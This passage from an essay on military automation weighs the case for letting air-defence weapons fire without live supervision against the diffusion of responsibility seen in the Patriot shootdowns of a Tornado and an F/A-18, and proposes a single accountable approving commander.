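The best argument for letting weapons fire without live supervision comes from missile defence. Suppose 20 ballistic missiles arrive within a minute, and an operator needs ten seconds to check each one. She can check only six, so if the system waits for her, the other 14 get through. Hawley criticises Patriot, but he thinks a mass attack clearly requires a high level of automation, and he warns that operators who trust the machine too little can also cause disaster. Jamming creates a similar problem for drones, because operators can't supervise them when the communication link is cut.

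In both situations people can still make decisions earlier. An air-defence commander can decide when to turn on automatic mode, for how long, in which direction and against which targets. She can ask the air force to keep its aircraft out of that part of the sky. The Defense Science Board suggested safe return corridors for this purpose.

But the more people share these decisions, the harder it is to say who is responsible for a mistake. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, warn of a gap between legal and moral responsibility. The Patriot cases show how this can happen. US Central Command found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had followed its rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). After the F/A-18 was lost, an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer who had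 given the order about the launchers, because he did not stop the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair and traced both accidents to choices that developers, trainers and commanders had made years before. According to an article reposted by the AI Incident Database, the dead pilot's father, a former combat pilot, told reporters that he did not hold the young soldiers responsible.

Hawley is probably right about the causes, but if responsibility is spread over 25 years of decisions, no one in particular has to answer for the deaths of two airmen in a Tornado. Ramos's mistake in Afghanistan was different because he had made the decision, and he told his commander so at once.

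One remedy is to record who made each choice about a weapon's use and to require one commander to approve all the choices together. She should have the right to refuse and enough training to know when to do so. Otherwise the army could blame her for a software fault she could not have detected. Before switching a battery like the one in Kuwait to automatic mode, she would have to confirm that it had its identification codes and a working link to headquarters. The Kuwait battery lacked the full set of codes and a direct link, so under this rule its commander should have refused.
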